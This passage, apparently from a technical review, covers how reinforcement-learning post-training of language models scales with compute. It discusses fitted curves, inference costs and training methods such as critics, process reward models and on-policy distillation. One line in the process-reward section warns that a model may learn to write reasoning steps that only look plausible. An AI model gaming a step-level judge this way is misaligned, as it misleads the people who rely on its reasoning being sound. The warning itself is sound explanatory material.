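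Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used the log-linear formula in a study of chess, where they could control everything the model had seen. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, gave them SFT on lines of possible moves, and then ran RL on puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right. Their runs were too short to show where the curve would level off, so they derived the formula as the straight line that best matches a short stretch of Khatri and colleagues' sigmoid, without claiming that the ceiling had gone away.

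The more original finding is that b grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens, so a model pre-trained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model with between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mathematical pre-training. As the total budget grew, the best split shifted toward RL, whose share rose from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter chess model.

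Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which announced a new model in April, contains the main curve published by a large developer in 2026. Meta reported that pass@1 and pass@16 on the training data both grew log-linearly during RL. A second graph shows accuracy rising smoothly on held-out tasks, which Meta took as evidence that the gains generalise predictably. In the announcement, Meta doesn't say how closely the held-out tasks resemble the training tasks or give an equation.

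Meta also measured compute in training steps, and each step uses more compute if rollouts get longer. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it roughly did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a straight line plotted against the logarithm of steps becomes half as steep when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Meta penalised long reasoning in training, so the slope for Muse Spark may change less.

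### A power law in the error rate

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, also describe their result as log-linear, but they take the logarithm of the error rate as well as of the compute. They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, and tested them on 500 held-out problems from the same collection. Their formula is

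log L = −k log C + E, with k = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

L is the share of held-out problems the model gets wrong, N is its number of parameters, and E sets the starting level. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies L by the same factor, 10^(−k). The accuracy gains shrink as fewer errors remain, and accuracy approaches 100%.

The exponent k grows with model size, but more slowly as models get larger. With the values fitted to the base models up to 32 billion parameters (K_max = 0.152 and N₀ = 17.4 billion), k is 0.044 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.122 for one with 72 billion. A tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about 10% of the smaller model's errors and about 25% of the larger one's. Halving the larger model's errors would take nearly 300 times the compute. Even for a model of unlimited size, with k at its maximum, it would take about 100 times the compute.

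These fits were close, and Tan and colleagues used the smaller models to predict how quickly the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. Meta's Llama 3 models followed the same formula with a lower K_max. More compute did not always require more problems. With total training held constant, repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, although 100 passes led to overfitting.

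### Alike over a short range, far apart later

The sigmoid example from earlier shows why such different formulas can all fit well. Suppose a researcher measures it only between a third of C_mid and three times C_mid, where the pass rate rises from 0.40 to 0.60. A log-linear law and a power law in the error rate can both pass through those two end points:

| Compute | Sigmoid | Log-linear | Power law in the error |
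|---|---|---|---|
| C_mid / 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C_mid | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 3 × C_mid | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 × C_mid | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 100 × C_mid | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 × C_mid | 0.70 | 1.13 | 0.86 |

Within the measured range, the three curves never differ by much more than one percentage point, which ordinary noise between runs would hide. At 100 times C_mid, the predicted failure rate is 30% under the sigmoid and 8% under the log-linear law. At 1,000 times C_mid, the log-linear law gives a pass rate above 100%, which is impossible. The law must therefore stop holding at some point, but it is unclear whether that happens near a 100% pass rate or well below it.

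Published fits seldom settle whether performance keeps improving with more training compute or levels off. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues fitted their own data with an S-shaped curve that levels off at an error rate above zero. When fitted to only the first 30% of each run, this curve predicted the rest about as well as the power law did, so their measurements are compatible with either outcome.

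The answer also depends on what a researcher measures. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, did not study language models, despite what the title might suggest. They trained small game-playing agents in two video-game environments, Starpilot and Craftax. Average scores did not extrapolate well to larger runs, but Elo ratings, which they computed by comparing the agents' scores in pairs, rose log-linearly with compute. A steady rise in Elo is itself a sigmoid in disguise. On the usual Elo scale, if an agent gains s points for each tenfold increase in compute, its chance of beating a fixed opponent is

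1 / (1 + (C₀/C)^(s/400))

where C₀ is the compute at which the two are equal. This is Khatri and colleagues' formula with R₀ = 0, A = 1 and B = s/400. A straight line on one measure and a levelling curve on another can therefore describe the same progress, and a benchmark may flatten because the model has run out of problems it can still learn to solve there while it goes on improving at harder ones.

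### From held-out problems to other tasks

For problems like those in training, a smooth curve lets a developer compare recipes using a fraction of the full compute and forecast the result of doubling a stable run. Some evidence suggests that the curve also tracks performance on related tasks. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, scores on the 2024 AIME rose along with the held-out pass rate, and longer rollouts, larger batches and a larger model improved both.

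But even within mathematics, with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled early while the held-out pass rate continued to rise. Khatri and colleagues say their work leaves open how well the gains generalise beyond the training distribution.

The curve is a poor guide to performance on tasks further from the training problems. As Tan and colleagues' models improved on the held-out mathematics problems, they also improved on other mathematics benchmarks, from grade-school questions to the AIME. But their scores on a programming test and on graduate-level science questions barely changed, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives both the sigmoid and the log-linear law as approximations to RL training. Its forecasts were reliable up to about twice the fitted compute on mathematics, but less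 reliable on coding and planning.

Adding a task to training helps, but that task's curve still needs its own measurements. When Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together, both pass rates followed sigmoids with similar ceilings, 0.595 and 0.615. The steepness was 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for code, so the mathematics curve alone would have mispredicted how quickly the code pass rate rises with compute. The ceilings also depend on how hard the chosen problems are, which is why Tan and colleagues warn against treating their coefficients as general constants.

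Forecasting AI that can do most intellectual work requires a curve of performance against training compute for long tasks with many kinds of tools, and neither study provides one. Khatri and colleagues leave agents and multi-turn RL to future work, and their formula assumes a fixed model and training set. Each time a developer adds new environments or starts again from a better base model, the curve changes.

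## How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning?

The scaling curves that Khatri, Tan and their colleagues fitted include only the compute used for training. But RL also tends to make a model write more before it answers, as it did with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and this takes more inference compute (the computation used to produce answers). A developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. If a model improves mainly by writing 30 times as much, each answer costs about 30 times as much, and having more customers doesn't lower that cost. Ord argues that most of the gain from RL has come from this longer reasoning. He adds that leading developers were already spending more on running their models than on training them.

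### Splitting the gain in Claude Sonnet 3.7

Separating the two effects requires scores at several answer lengths for the same model before and after RL, which outsiders rarely have. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, 2025) approximates this comparison using Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model. Ord assumed that Anthropic had built Sonnet 3.7 from the October 2024 release of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which users call Sonnet 3.6.

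Sonnet 3.7's scores lie near a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of tokens it writes. Ord used this line to estimate what Sonnet 3.7 would score if it wrote as little as Sonnet 3.6. The difference between that estimate and Sonnet 3.6's actual score is the gain from RL at a fixed length. The rest of the improvement comes from writing more tokens.

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
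|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice olympiad problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH the longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens, and on GPQA Diamond more than 10 times as many.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had used the same data to suggest that about half the gain came from RL training and half from longer reasoning. They compared Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7 when its reasoning mode was switched off. Even then, Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much as Sonnet 3.6, so they attributed some of the gain from length to RL. Ord's method corrects for this difference in length.

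The 92% figure is probably too high. Sonnet 3.6 scored so close to zero on the mock AIME that the straight line must bend there, although Ord found that the gain from length stayed much larger than the other gain with any S-shaped curve. More fundamentally, the two gains are not independent. Sonnet 3.6 could not make good use of 30 times as many tokens, and RL taught Sonnet 3.7 to do so. The percentages therefore measure how much of the improvement a developer has to pay for at every use, rather than how much would have happened without RL.

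### The slopes in OpenAI's charts

Sonnet 3.7 had only a little RL by later standards, so the split might change as developers use more RL. Ord's evidence on this comes mainly from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot accuracy on the AIME against the logarithm of compute, with one varying the compute used for RL and the other the compute used to answer each question. The original graphs had no numbers on the compute axis, but a later version marks relative amounts and confirms that each graph covers about a 100-fold range.

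Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, and more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is therefore about half as steep. When compute is on a logarithmic scale, half the slope means twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain:

increase in RL compute = (increase in inference compute)^r, where r = inference slope / RL slope

With r = 2, matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference takes 100² = 10,000 times as much RL. A tenfold increase in RL gives the same gain as using about three times (√10) as many tokens per answer.

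The figure of 10,000 is rounded. Inference gains 60 points over two tenfold steps, or 30 per step, while RL gains 33 points over two steps, or 16.5 per step. The ratio of these slopes, r, is about 1.8, and 100^1.8 is about 4,000. Because r is an exponent, the result is very sensitive to the slopes. It would be 1,000 if r were 1.5, and 100 if the slopes were equal.

Ord checked the rule against a training curve from OpenAI's launch of o3, the model that followed o1. The curve covers three tenfold increases in RL compute for o1 and one more for o3. Accuracy on a version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase, which agrees well with the first chart.

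Ord then compared models at equal scores. If o3 had ten times as much RL as o1, the rule predicts that o3 should reach any given score with about a third of the tokens, and OpenAI's graphs show roughly this. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software. This would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but Ord has no figure for GPT-5's RL compute and infers the increase from the drop in tokens. The GPT-5 result is therefore consistent with the rule but doesn't test it.

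The comparisons also assume that RL compute caused the difference between models. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, better pre-training can't explain the improvement. Better training problems or a better algorithm could still explain it, in which case the extra compute alone would account for less than a threefold reduction in tokens.

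The inference slope has wider support than the RL slope. Ord finds that using 100 times as much inference compute raises scores from about 20% to 80% for Sonnet 3.7 on the mock AIME and for several OpenAI models on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. For some other combinations of model and benchmark, scores level off below 80% or improve more slowly. The RL training curves all come from one company and one mathematics exam.

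### From an exam score to a GPT-sized jump

Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as its predecessor. Ord estimates how much RL compute would have to grow to produce a comparable improvement. Andy Jones's 2021 study of board games and a 2023 Epoch AI report by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson both equate a 100-fold increase in training compute with a roughly 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Ord squares this figure to convert inference into RL, which gives a roughly 1,000,000-fold increase in RL compute.

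The conversion from training to inference is the weakest link. Both estimates are older than o1, and Jones's comes from systems that play board games. The second conversion comes from competition mathematics, whereas the jumps between GPT models improved performance at almost everything. Chaining the two also compounds their errors, because the exponents multiply:

| Inference increase equal to 100× training | RL increase equal to 100× inference | RL increase equal to 100× training |
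|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The first row is Ord's estimate. Each of the other rows changes one of his two exchange rates, and none of the changes is far-fetched, because both rates are based on few measurements. Ord calls the million-fold figure an educated guess. It supports the view that RL is a compute-inefficient substitute for pre-training, but a forecast that depends on the exact number would be unreliable.

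### When RL stops being cheap

Poor returns from scaling RL matter less when RL uses only a small share of training compute. Suppose pre-training uses 1 unit of compute and RL uses 0.01. Increasing RL tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 units, or about 9%. If RL already uses as much compute as pre-training, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 units.

| RL cost before (pre-training = 1) | Total before | Total after 10× more RL | Total multiplied by |
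|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 |

Ord estimated in late 2025 that developers had increased RL compute about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase would multiply that total cost by about 500,000, which Ord rounds up to a million. As an illustration, he says a million-fold increase for xAI's Grok 4, which was trained on 200,000 GPUs, would require five new data centres of the same size for every existing GPU, and five years of the world's electricity.

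This part of the argument is mostly arithmetic. It doesn't depend on the 10,000-fold rule and would hold for any method that started from a tiny share of the budget. But more RL can still be worthwhile once it is no longer cheap. By Ord's own exchange rate, ten times as much RL improves performance as much as tripling the tokens per answer. If pre-training and RL have each cost 1 unit so far, the extra RL costs 9 units once, while tripling the tokens adds about twice the original cost of running the model. RL is therefore cheaper if running the model over its lifetime would have cost more than 4.5 units, a little over twice the existing training bill. A heavily used model could pass that mark, but one that is replaced after a few months might not.

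How soon a developer faces this choice depends on how much compute RL already uses relative to pre-training, which few developers publish. Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Ord reports a widespread belief that o3's RL used far less than the roughly 10²⁵ arithmetic operations spent on pre-training. The clearest sign of a larger share in 2025 was a chart in xAI's July launch video for Grok 4, which showed bars of about equal size for pre-training and RL. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. His original essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), allowed for one more low-cost tenfold increase in RL compute, while the version he issued as a paper in November allowed for a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

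In 2026 the code-editor company Cursor reportedly used more compute for RL on its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the base model. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, attributes this to a disclosure by Cursor and also describes a twentyfold increase in RL on the same base. If RL compute finished just above pre-training compute, it must have started at about 5% of it, so the twentyfold increase less than doubled total compute. Another twentyfold increase would multiply the total by more than ten. One specialised coding model is weak evidence about the largest developers, but it suggests that a developer may choose to use more compute for RL than for pre-training.

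### How much better algorithms could change

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) is the most direct reply to Ord. It accepts much of his account, including that extra inference often helps more than extra RL on tasks a model can already solve with more thinking. It also agrees that RL makes new tasks possible largely by allowing a model to use longer outputs productively.

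Its first objection is that the 10,000-fold rule relies on slopes taken from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and that outsiders don't know the training details. Ord's paper includes the labelled version of the chart, which supplies the missing numbers but doesn't resolve the complaint about too little data. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* had already warned against reading too much into such graphs. Many methods give logarithmic returns, so a straight line on these axes doesn't show whether o1 uses compute any better than brute force.

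The second objection is that RL algorithms have improved since o1. In the comparison Epoch AI cites, for example, ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as GRPO's. If the slope also doubled for the largest models, r would fall from 2 to 1, and 100 times as much RL would give the same gain as 100 times as much inference. It is unknown whether this would happen, because the ScaleRL runs used much less compute than o1 and o3. Epoch AI also points out that OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of the total cost. It adds that developers have since focused much of their effort on new kinds of tasks instead of pushing mathematics and code as far as possible.

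The 10,000-fold rule is therefore a fair summary of OpenAI's models up to o3, where two charts agree. It is much less reliable for RL in general, because the slope depends on the algorithm and the training problems, and a developer in 2026 is unlikely to be using the same ones as o1.

### The falling cost of the same answer

Epoch AI also objects to the word "persistent". The price of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly, even though a developer pays for inference at every use. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting reached the same accuracy with about 5 million.

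GPT-5.2 used nearly nine times fewer tokens, but each token cost about three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold in a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

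Several changes contribute to this. Developers use a strong model's reasoning to train smaller models that cost less to run, a technique called distillation. They also train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, and improve the software that runs them. Better chips contribute less. Epoch AI separately estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023. If the total fall is 5 to 10 times a year, everything other than chips accounts for a three- to sevenfold fall.

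Epoch AI thinks the trend could slow. A model may need some minimum size to handle long tasks with tools, and heavily distilled models seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. If so, the cost of a dependable answer has fallen less than the cost of an answer on a benchmark.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a later and larger Epoch AI study, found an even faster fall. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, the cost of achieving a given score had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, highlights one example from the study. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at a cost of about $0.30 a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna achieved roughly the same score for $0.0004 a question.

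These figures track the cheapest way to reach each score, but a customer who has built a product around one model may not switch every time a cheaper one appears. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Louis Zhu (2026) instead built an index from the posted prices of hundreds of models, adjusted for capability. At constant capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval: 10% to 59%). Other ways of handling errors in the capability scores gave rates from about 29% to 59%. Nearly all of the fall came when new models arrived at prices similar to those of weaker ones, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

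A 40% fall is a 1.7-fold drop, far short of 13-fold, but Zhu's index and Roodman's study measure different things. A price per token does not reflect any saving from shorter reasoning, which accounted for the entire saving in the FrontierMath case. Ord's argument depends on the cost of a completed task, which is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used.

Zhu also tried to measure the change in cost per task, but the result was inconclusive. In logarithms, one version of the per-task index rose by 0.31 a year, another rose by 0.79 and a third fell by 0.48, and all the intervals include zero. The result is inconclusive because Zhu had token counts from only one measurement, in the summer of 2026, and had to apply them to every earlier month. The series also covers only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of cheapest options, so Zhu says it can't be used to test the 13-fold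 figure. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper. The evidence for a steep fall in cost per task therefore still comes from benchmark questions answered by the cheapest suitable model.

### Longer reasoning or longer tasks?

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but reaching the best available performance still required higher spending. On some benchmarks, much of the apparent progress came from using more expensive models. This supports Ord's claim for tasks the best models have only just become able to do, and Epoch AI agrees that users initially pay a lot for inference on such tasks.

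A model's cost per task can also rise because the tasks are larger. Building software takes more tokens than correcting one line of it, just as it takes a person more hours. The AI safety group Redwood Research, in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, proposes comparing the model's cost with what a person would charge for the same task. If an old model did one-hour tasks for 5% of the human cost and a new one does ten-hour tasks for 5%, the new model costs ten times as much per task, but AI labour has not become less competitive. Redwood counts only a rise in the percentage as inference scaling.

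Ord's broadest conclusion is that developers may be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence and will have to rely on giving models more time to reason. But his own comparison of o1 and o3 suggests otherwise. O3 reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens, so OpenAI's changes had made the model use each token better. The saving was small for a tenfold increase in RL compute. If RL and pre-training each took half of the training compute, repeating the saving in the same way would multiply the total training cost by 5.5. How serious an obstacle this is depends on how much more improvement developers can get from each unit of RL compute.

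## Can the training be made more efficient?

Researchers have tried several ways to get more improvement from the same RL compute. Some methods give the model feedback on each part of a rollout instead of a single score at the end. Others raise the share of rollouts that succeed, or divide the same number of rollouts differently. A method may raise the best performance training can reach, or it may only help training reach the same performance sooner. Some methods also need a better model to learn from.

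### One wrong answer, scored three ways

Suppose a model has to work out 5 + 2 × 3, and two of its eight rollouts reach the right answer, 11. One of the other six adds before multiplying and gets 21. In the table below, each piece of that rollout counts as one token, and the probabilities are invented.

| Piece of the rollout | Model's probability | Teacher's probability | Chance of success afterwards | Signal from outcome reward | Signal from value function | Signal from teacher |
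|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "First" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| "add 5 and 2" | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.25 | −0.23 | −3.00 |
| "to get 7" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| "then multiply by 3" | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.01 | −0.25 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| "to get 21" | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.01 | 0 |

With an outcome reward, every token in a response gets the same advantage, −0.25 in Dr. GRPO. The update therefore discourages the harmless word "First" as much as the mistake.

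A value function is a second network that predicts the chance of success from what the model has written so far. In the simplest version, each token's signal is the change it causes in that prediction. The changes still add up to −0.25, but nearly all of the total now comes from the mistake.

The teacher is another model that reads the same rollout. Its signal is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the model's, so the mistake gets ln(0.03/0.60) = −3.00. This column uses a different scale from the other two, so only its pattern can be compared with theirs.

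If all eight rollouts had failed, the outcome reward would give no signal. An accurate value function would give none either, because it would predict failure from the start. The teacher's −3.00 would be unchanged. A value function learns only from rewards, so it can only redistribute the little information they carry. A teacher adds information from outside the rewards.

### Value functions and step-level scores

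The second network in PPO is a value function, or critic. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that a critic clearly helps recent versions of PPO on long chains of thought, where GRPO's group averages are less reliable.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They kept the rest of the update rule the same. In the longest tasks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model worked in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests marked the result. PPO with 128 rollouts per update matched the score of GRPO with 512, and used about 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 rollouts per update, the methods scored within 0.6 points of each other, and GRPO used 18–29% less compute.

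The critic's advantage fades because it makes updates less noisy but can also tilt them in the wrong direction. Averaging over more rollouts removes noise but not a tilt. Wei and colleagues approximate how closely an update points in the ideal direction as

alignment ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here B is the number of rollouts per update and ν measures the noise. The constant c is the alignment with unlimited rollouts, where 1 is a perfect match.

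Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 rollouts per update, PPO's alignment is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.30. With 10,000 rollouts, PPO's is 0.80 and GRPO's is 0.95. Their alignments are equal at 1,500 rollouts.

Longer tasks raise that crossing point. In a simulated running task, GRPO's noise measure rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes lengthened from 5 actions to 200. In the longest version, PPO still led at the largest batch size unless it relied very heavily on the critic's predictions.

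In the language-model experiments, using a critic mostly reduced the number of rollouts needed and did not raise the final score. The method doesn't require a stronger model, but Wei and colleagues showed their critics the reference answers or grading tests, which the model being trained could not see. They also did only one training run for each terminal configuration.

A process reward model is a learned judge that scores each reasoning step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a typical reward for step t as

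rₜ = log q(step t is correct | problem, steps so far)

where q is the judge's estimated probability. A developer has to apply this formula carefully. Ten steps that the judge considers 90% likely to be correct earn a total of −1.05, while a one-step guess at 50% earns −0.69. Without a correction for length, the guess wins.

The textbook says step-level supervision is highly effective in mathematics but warns that a model may learn to write steps that only look plausible. *ConsensusBench* (2026) adds that the learned judges that score steps are expensive to train and often generalise poorly to steps unlike those they learned from. It proposes splitting the final outcome into smaller results that a program can check, which would give more feedback without a learned judge.

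### A teacher that grades every token

In ordinary distillation, a student model learns from text that a teacher generated, so it is never trained to recover from its own mistakes. This matters most in long answers. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the rollout and the teacher grades every token, as in the last column of the table. The teacher only has to process the rollout, which is much faster than generating one, and it can grade unfinished rollouts.

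Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, cites a comparison by Alibaba's Qwen team of two ways to train a model that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours.

Thinking Machines then tried the method on Qwen3-8B-Base. After SFT on 400,000 examples the model scored 60%, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. Extrapolating from the SFT curve, Thinking Machines estimated that further SFT would need about 2 million examples to reach 70%. That would take 9 times the compute of the distillation, or 30 times if the teacher also had to write the examples. These comparisons exclude the compute used to train the teacher.

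In another experiment, Thinking Machines removed any advantage a bigger or better-trained teacher might have. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than ten steps, with 50 to 100 times less compute. Part of the saving came from the shorter rollouts and smaller batches that the denser signal allows. Training on a single problem, with 5,120 rollouts, also came close to the teacher's score.

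Thinking Machines concludes that RL uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy and little to learn the strategy once it has found it. Distillation can skip the search only if a teacher model has already done it. Suppose RL takes 100 units of compute and distilling the result takes 1 or 2. A developer who wants one model saves nothing, because the teacher must first be trained with RL. A developer who wants ten similar models uses 109 to 118 units instead of 1,000. Distillation therefore greatly reduces the compute needed to catch up with an existing model, but it doesn't show how the best model improves.

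The best models can still benefit from distillation when several teachers have different strengths. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra trained specialists in separate domains, then combined them in one student, usually of the same size. Training one model on each domain in turn often damages skills it learned earlier, and this method avoids that problem. But the specialists still had to learn their skills through RL.

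A student also doesn't automatically reach its teacher's level. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) describes distilling Qwen3-8B into models with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. On three mathematics benchmarks, a student's average coverage, meaning the share of problems it could solve at least once in 32 or 48 attempts, usually changed by about 10 percentage points or less. Problems the student had never solved before distillation supplied at most an eighth of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. In one large exception, on hard problems, the 4-billion-parameter student's coverage of the 2026 AIME rose from 40% to 70%.

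The smallest students also lost much of their ability to stop reasoning and give an answer. When a rollout ran too long, the teacher assigned almost no probability to stopping at any point, so the student had no signal for where to stop.

Another weakness shown in the table is that the teacher doesn't penalise "21", because 21 follows from the earlier mistake. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) reports that after such errors a student can move closer to its teacher without becoming more accurate. A stronger teacher won't necessarily help. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the highest-scoring teacher was the least effective, apparently because its reasoning was too different from the student's. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reports training that stalled while student and teacher still disagreed substantially. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training*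 (2026) warns that once a student catches up with a fixed teacher, the teacher's feedback may damage rollouts that were already successful.

### Learning from error messages

A failed program often produces an error message that explains the failure, but ordinary RL reduces it to a reward of 0. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, developed a method called SDPO that uses the message. After an attempt, the software shows the same model the problem together with the error message, a successful rollout from the same group, or both. It then recalculates the probability of every token in the original attempt. Each token's signal is

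Aₜ = log [ π(yₜ | problem, feedback, earlier tokens) / π(yₜ | problem, earlier tokens) ]

In the arithmetic example, the feedback might be "multiply before adding". If this lowers the model's probability of "add 5 and 2" from 0.60 to 0.06, the signal is ln(0.06/0.60) = −2.30. The model acts as its own teacher and has to process each rollout one more time, which usually adds little computation.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO with Qwen3-8B on 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The untrained model solved 27.9%, an improved version of GRPO reached 41.2%, and SDPO reached 48.8%. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the rollouts. The training and test problems appear to have been the same, with half of the unit tests withheld during training, so this result is weak evidence of how well SDPO works on new problems.

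The researchers did separate training and test questions in their experiments on science and tool use. The verifier here gave only a mark, so SDPO used successful rollouts as feedback on failed ones. It averaged 70.2%, against 66.6% for GRPO. GRPO did better in biology, but SDPO had its largest gain in chemistry, where one model reached 80.0% after five hours while the best GRPO run reached 57.5%.

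Both the detail of the signal and the content of the feedback seem to matter. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's signals into one number per rollout, the method still beat GRPO, but by less. In a separate comparison on the programming problems, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with successful rollouts alone, and 48.3% with both.

SDPO can also learn before the model has solved a problem, which GRPO can't do from that problem alone. The researchers chose nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved in 64 attempts and trained a separate copy of the model on each. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases, against 41.5% for repeated sampling from the untrained model. It also solved one problem that the other methods never did. Even when shown the feedback, the untrained model solved almost none of these problems on its first try, so SDPO did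 more than copy a solution the model could already write. Nine problems are a small sample, but the result is some evidence that SDPO can extend a model's abilities without a stronger teacher.

The method needs a capable model and useful feedback. It barely improved on GRPO with the smallest Qwen3 models and did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

SDPO had a more serious problem in mathematics. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics problems with GRPO and with SDPO. GRPO raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 54.7% to 56.0%, while SDPO, with full solutions as feedback, lowered it by about 40%.

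Kim and colleagues blame the teacher's confidence. On a set of 100 problems, the model used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 183 times per answer when it worked alone, but only 9 times when it was given the solution. A student that imitates the more confident style stops checking its work, even though it doesn't have the solution. In a related test, SFT on 800 correct answers that the model had written with the solution available reduced its AIME score from 54.8% to 20.2%. SFT on the same number of correct answers written without the solution reduced it only to 51.0%.

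This complicates one of SDPO's main attractions, its shorter answers. In the science and tool-use experiments, they were at least three times shorter on average than GRPO's, which reduces the inference cost that Ord worries about. Kim and colleagues suggest that a brief, confident style works when training covers a narrow range of tasks, but fails on varied or unfamiliar problems where the model must detect its own mistakes. Giving the teacher a solution without its chain of thought reduced the damage but did not remove it.

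### Preparing the model before RL

If mid-training raises a model's pass rate on a set of problems from 0.1% to 5%, the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains both a success and a failure rises from 0.8% to 34%. About 42 times as many groups then provide a training signal for GRPO.

Mid-training can also supply knowledge that the model lacks. Thinking Machines tested this with its own company documents, which Qwen3-8B had never seen:

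| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

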